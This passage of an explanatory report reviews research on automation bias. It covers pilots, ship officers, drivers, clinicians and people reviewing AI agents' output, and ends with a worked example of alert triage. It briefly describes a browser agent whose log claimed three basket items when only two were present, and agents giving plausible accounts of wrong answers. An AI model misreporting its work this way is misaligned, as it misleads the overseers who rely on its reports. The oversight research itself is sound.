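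### Taking the task back for a while

People can also stay in practice by occasionally doing the aid's job themselves. In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, ten minutes of manual engine monitoring helped participants catch the automation's failures for roughly the next 40 minutes, so people would not have to take over often, at least within a working session.

Ten minutes of manual work may help because, like seeing the aid fail, it reminds people that malfunctions happen. But the change of activity alone could also explain the benefit. The experiment had no comparison group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task, so it is unclear whether the manual work itself was necessary.

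In one group, the researchers gave the task back only to people who had been monitoring poorly. This spares the others some extra work, but it would be hard to do in an airliner. The researchers could identify poor monitors because the automation failed often enough for them to count the misses. An aid that almost never fails would produce too few misses to count, so an airline would have to give the task back on a fixed schedule or find another measure of monitoring, such as tracking pilots' eyes.

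Manual control also has drawbacks that depend on the task. Flying by hand on a clear day gives a pilot useful practice and could help preserve skills like those Casner's pilots had partly lost. Switching off an engine alert so the crew can practise watching the gauges would remove a protection from a passenger flight. Practice without that kind of aid belongs in a simulator, where it is much the same as training with failures.

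### Ranking the measures

From strongest to weakest, the evidence supports the measures in roughly this order:

| Measure | Effect | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the aid fail in training | Large reduction in errors, limited to the type of failure experienced | Small groups of students in one laboratory, tested within hours |
| Taking the task back for ten minutes | More failures caught afterwards | One experiment, on silent failures only |
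| Accountability for performance or accuracy | Fewer errors among students | No significant effect among airline pilots |
| Explaining the errors and requiring checks | Fewer wrong directives followed by students, no change in missed events | No effect among professional crews |
| Requiring checks without explaining the errors | No significant effect | Too few students to rule out a moderate benefit |
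| A second person | No significant effect | The co-pilots were doing arithmetic |
| A "Verify" prompt on every directive | No significant effect among students or professional crews | Only one simple form of prompt |

The order of the first two measures is debatable. Training with failures comes first because more than one experiment supports it and it has worked against both kinds of error, though never both at once. There is no evidence from airline pilots for either measure. The next two measures in the table worked with students but then failed with pilots, so the first two may rank higher partly because they have not been tested with airline pilots.

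Skitka's experiment measured only whether a busy colleague notices an aid's mistakes. A second pilot also shares the workload and can take over if the first becomes ill, so the second person's low ranking is not a reason to fly with one pilot. An airline can reasonably rely on the second pilot for those purposes while assuming that both pilots may miss an error by the aid.

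## What do the experiments imply for people supervising automation in other fields?

People who supervise automation in other fields make the same errors as the pilots and students, but at very different rates. Pathologists in one trial accepted a computer's mistakes about one time in ten, while radiologists in another experiment misread more than half of the mammograms for which a computer gave wrong advice. Error rates from cockpit simulators are therefore poor predictors of error rates in hospitals or offices.

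The conditions behind the errors carry over better to other fields. In most of the cockpit experiments, the aid was usually right, the person had other tasks, checking independent evidence took effort, and people could work for some time without seeing a failure. Errors can occur even when one of these conditions is missing. For example, pilots stalled after following the icing aid, although it was often wrong.

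### Plants and cars

Process control, such as running a chemical plant, resembles cockpit work because operators have gauges that do not depend on the aid. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people diagnosed problems in a simulated process. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that was right for several trials and then failed for the first time, giving either no advice or wrong advice.

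While the aid worked, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. When it failed, missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, and wrong advice lowered accuracy much more. Skitka's students also erred more often when the aid gave a wrong directive than when it gave none.

Missing advice is probably less dangerous than a silent failure, because someone who expects a diagnosis and gets none is reminded to work it out themselves. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is lower. This would help only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

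In a driving simulator, 20 people tried an automated highway on which cars followed each other in close formation. When the automation failed, drivers had to take over to avoid ending up 10 centimetres behind the car in front. Only half took over. With so few drivers tested, the share of all drivers who would take over could be between about 27% and 73%.

Participants rated this part of the test as the riskiest, so some of the other half may have noticed the shrinking gap and expected the system to correct it. The system had already driven them a quarter of a second behind another car, which few people would attempt by hand. Drivers in two later simulator experiments reacted quickly to conspicuous events, such as a pedestrian crossing, but often did not react when the automation failed.

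The highway drivers had little else to do, so this error does not seem to require competing tasks. On real roads, drivers often take up other tasks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes a former president of Tesla who missed motorway exits while testing the company's Autopilot because he was "immersed in emails or calls". In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

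American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Like the accident files on airliners, this count leaves out crashes that the system prevented. But the crashes suggest that automation can lead people to take on a competing task by making the original one seem to need little attention.

### A ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground near Nantucket Island. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

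The NTSB found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come apart 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the switch and steered by these estimates for more than 33 hours.

As a safeguard, the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoned position, and would have sounded an alarm if they were more than 200 metres apart. But once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, both positions contained the same error, so they matched.

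Better evidence was available. MarineLink, a trade publication, reports that a warning light on the GPS receiver flashed continuously, but the receiver was in a chart room that officers seldom visited at sea. The ship also had Loran-C, a separate system that used land-based radio stations. The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS stopped working, and the second officer said he did not use it to check the GPS.

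The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions on the last afternoon, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe because, if the ship had drifted at a steady rate, it was already about 14 miles off course, and the wind and sea had pushed it west. He may have misremembered the comparison, much as pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that had not appeared, but he was also under investigation and had a reason to say he had checked.

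He also expected to pass a buoy at about 19:20, and a radar target appeared at the right time and place. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing what it was, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. Later that evening, lookouts reported yellow and red lights that the second officer did not investigate. The captain visited the bridge repeatedly and asked about the buoys, but he checked the ship's progress on a chart and a display that both used the GPS position, so he had no independent evidence of where the ship was.

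Three of the four conditions fit this accident well. The GPS was usually right, its failure was rare, and checking it meant consulting another receiver or walking to another room. But the watch was quiet and visibility was good, so the officers had few competing tasks. Like the highway experiment, the accident suggests that people can rely too much on automation even when their workload is light.

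### Clinicians with wrong advice

Medicine has the largest number of recent experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

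| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped here, which counts against a general rule that experience makes people more vulnerable. But even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, so it overstates how much worse bad advice is than no advice. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read.

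Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system for examining lung tissue. Pathologists made 5,264 observations with the system's help, and only 12 of these (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. But the system was wrong only 120 times, so pathologists adopted its error in 10% of the cases where they could have. The trial is good evidence that the system did little harm overall, and weaker evidence that pathologists are good at catching its errors.

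In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. Experts corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice only 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often they gave way to wrong advice, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

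Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also interpreted images before they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or 9.6 points among students. Forming an opinion first may have protected people in both experiments, as the research on diversion airports suggested it might. But the tasks differ too much from the mammogram experiment to prove this, and neither experiment directly compared this order with showing the AI's answer first.

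*AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. The paper also describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4, a large language model, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. Those physicians apparently benefited little from the good advice available to them, which is the opposite of overreliance.

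*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, likewise found ten that described overreliance or related biases and others that described clinicians who dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little. A study can detect overreliance only if it includes wrong advice and records what people do with it, so ten out of 57 is not an estimate of how common overreliance is.

Low trust may not prevent the errors either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment, mostly with nurses, in which participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied mostly on their own judgement. The difference may be that the dermatologists, as specialists judging familiar images,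 had better evidence of their own.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task, such as writing a program or finding information online, and a person then reviews the result. According to a survey cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% of deployed agent systems rely mainly on human evaluation. The reviewer's job differs from a pilot's in three ways that probably make it harder.

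People supervising automation in other fields often have no independent gauge to check it against. A pilot who doubts a fire message can look at the exhaust temperature, but someone who doubts a computer program has to devise a test that would expose the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people do this. In the study, 36 Python programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the compulsory checks on two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect on the other two.

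In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got on the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
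| Checked beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). They nearly always checked something, so an instruction to check the agent's work would have changed little. The most common reason for failure was not knowing what to check. The Berlin students did not have this problem, because they had learned in training which readings confirmed each diagnosis. On five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, which is like looking at a gauge without taking in the reading.

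When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager could not use their confidence to decide which work to check again. Time spent on the task was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

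The experiment had no group that wrote the programs without an agent, so it does not show that the agent caused people to overlook defects. The agent also started with wrong code on four of the six tasks, whereas a cockpit aid rarely fails. Still, people missed most of the hidden defects even though they had seen the agent fail openly and the researchers had told them that the compulsory checks covered only basic functions.

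An agent's failures can also look plausible, because a language model usually gives a sensible account of how it reached a wrong answer, whereas a broken gauge may show an impossible value. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping basket, though the browser showed only two.

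The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it, compared with 73% with a simpler display. The averages in the paper imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the simpler display.

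When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. That is a large effect (Hedges' g of 0.85, or 0.85 standard deviations), but its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The green ticks may have contributed, because they appeared beside every requirement the agent concluded it had met, even when it was wrong. As on the Royal Majesty, the check came from the same source as the error.

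The third difference is the amount of material people have to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to an agent's actions after being asked repeatedly to approve them. Reviewing everything carefully could take longer than doing the task by hand. Systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A likely reason is that the second system gave better clues about which results were wrong.

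A person reviewing an AI system has some advantages over a pilot. A programmer can repeat tests as needed, undo a mistake, and usually take more time than a pilot has in a stall. An organisation can preserve these advantages by having agents work on a copy and by allowing enough time for review.

### What institutions have concluded

Kahn and colleagues conclude that having a person "in the loop" cannot prevent all accidents. They recommend that developers set standards for what users must understand about a system, that designers follow a consistent philosophy and explain any departure from it to existing users, and that organisations review their policies as the technology changes.

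Their military example shows why the third level matters. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are similar air-defence systems, but Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said Patriot training emphasised drills over judgement. In 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents that killed three people. In some of these incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the attack, and the person confirmed it.

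The Navy trained AEGIS crews to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Teaching people to distrust a system therefore risks making them disregard it when it is right.

These cases show how each kind of error can happen, but they are weak evidence for particular remedies. Kahn and colleagues chose cases with known disasters, and the two services differed in many ways besides their policies. The recommendation on user understanding is sensible for car owners, who may receive new driving features in a software update with no training. It would be less help to the pilots in the false-fire experiment, who already understood the aid's limits.

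Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical care, so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

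Being able to override a system helps only if the person notices that it is wrong. The article also requires two people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, with some exceptions. This is better than simply adding a colleague, which made no measurable difference among Skitka's students. But two people who compare the same poor photograph with the same suggested match may still make the same mistake.

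### Is it enough to know about the bias?

Knowing that automation can err is probably not enough to protect the people supervising it from its mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into its suggestions for half of the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower.

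Even after 20 hours of training, physicians in the trial were still misled by the AI's errors, though they were free to ignore its advice. The course may still have helped, since all the physicians had taken it and untrained physicians might have done worse. The comparison group received error-free advice, which may have raised its scores above what physicians would achieve alone.

This agrees with the cockpit research, in which explaining the errors had at best a modest effect on students and none on professional crews. People also can't work out which of 50 outputs is wrong from a general awareness of automation bias. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment needed to know that refunds were a risk, which they would not have learned from a lecture on automation bias.

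Experiencing failures may help more, as it did in Berlin. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their work. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory checks, but they recognised more defects. Practice could also explain the improvement, because no group continued without seeing its results.

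The benefit of a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when it had done a task correctly in between. (The paper's other figures fit 13 of 24 better.) Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. The Berlin students, who knew which readings to check, kept checking carefully for much longer.

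### An operator reviewing AI alerts

A worked example shows how these limits interact. Suppose that an AI system monitors a company's computer network and sends an operator 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, each with a recommended response. The other numbers are also invented:

- The recommendation is wrong for 10 of the 200 alerts.
- A careful check uses evidence the AI did not supply, takes six minutes and always exposes a wrong recommendation.
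- A quick look takes one minute and exposes 40% of wrong recommendations, about the share of hidden defects that the programmers fixed.

Careful checks of every alert would take 20 hours. If the operator checks *n* alerts carefully and glances at the rest, the shift is full when

6*n* + (200 − *n*) = 480

which gives *n* = 56. If the operator chooses these 56 at random, the other 144 alerts contain an average of 7.2 wrong recommendations. The operator accepts 60% of those, or about 4.3 a shift. Other arrangements give very different results:

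| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations accepted per shift |
|---|---|
| One operator, careful checks chosen at random | 4.3 |
| Careful checks cover 8 of the 10 errors | 1.2 |
| Careful checks cover only 1 of the 10 errors | 5.4 |
| Twice as many alerts and errors, checks chosen at random | 11.5 |
| Two operators, each reviewing every alert independently | 1.9 |
| Two operators, each reviewing half of the alerts | 1.4 |

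Accurately marking which recommendations are doubtful helps more here than adding a second operator. Misleading marks are worse than none, because they direct careful checks away from the errors. Doubling the number of alerts more than doubles the errors accepted, because quick looks then take up most of the operator's shift and leave time for only 16 careful checks.

Two operators do better by dividing the alerts than by repeating each other's work, because each then has time to check most of their share carefully. The figure for repeated work also assumes that the operators make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if both see the same plausible explanation from the AI.

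The most doubtful assumption is that careful checks always expose errors. If they are as generic as many of the programmers' checks and expose only half of the errors, the single operator accepts an average of 5.7 wrong recommendations a shift, compared with 6 from glancing at all 200 alerts. Nearly five hours of extra work would prevent an average of 0.3 errors a shift.

None of this helps with attacks that the AI never flags. Suppose two such attacks are hidden among 9,800 other events, and the operator spends an hour each shift carefully checking ten of these events at random. The operator would find a missed attack about once in 490 shifts. The same hour could have gone to 12 careful checks of alerts, so the operator would also accept about 176 more wrong recommendations over those shifts. A second detector would be a better way to look for missed attacks, provided it does not miss the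 same ones. The Royal Majesty's two position estimates had that weakness because they shared the same error.
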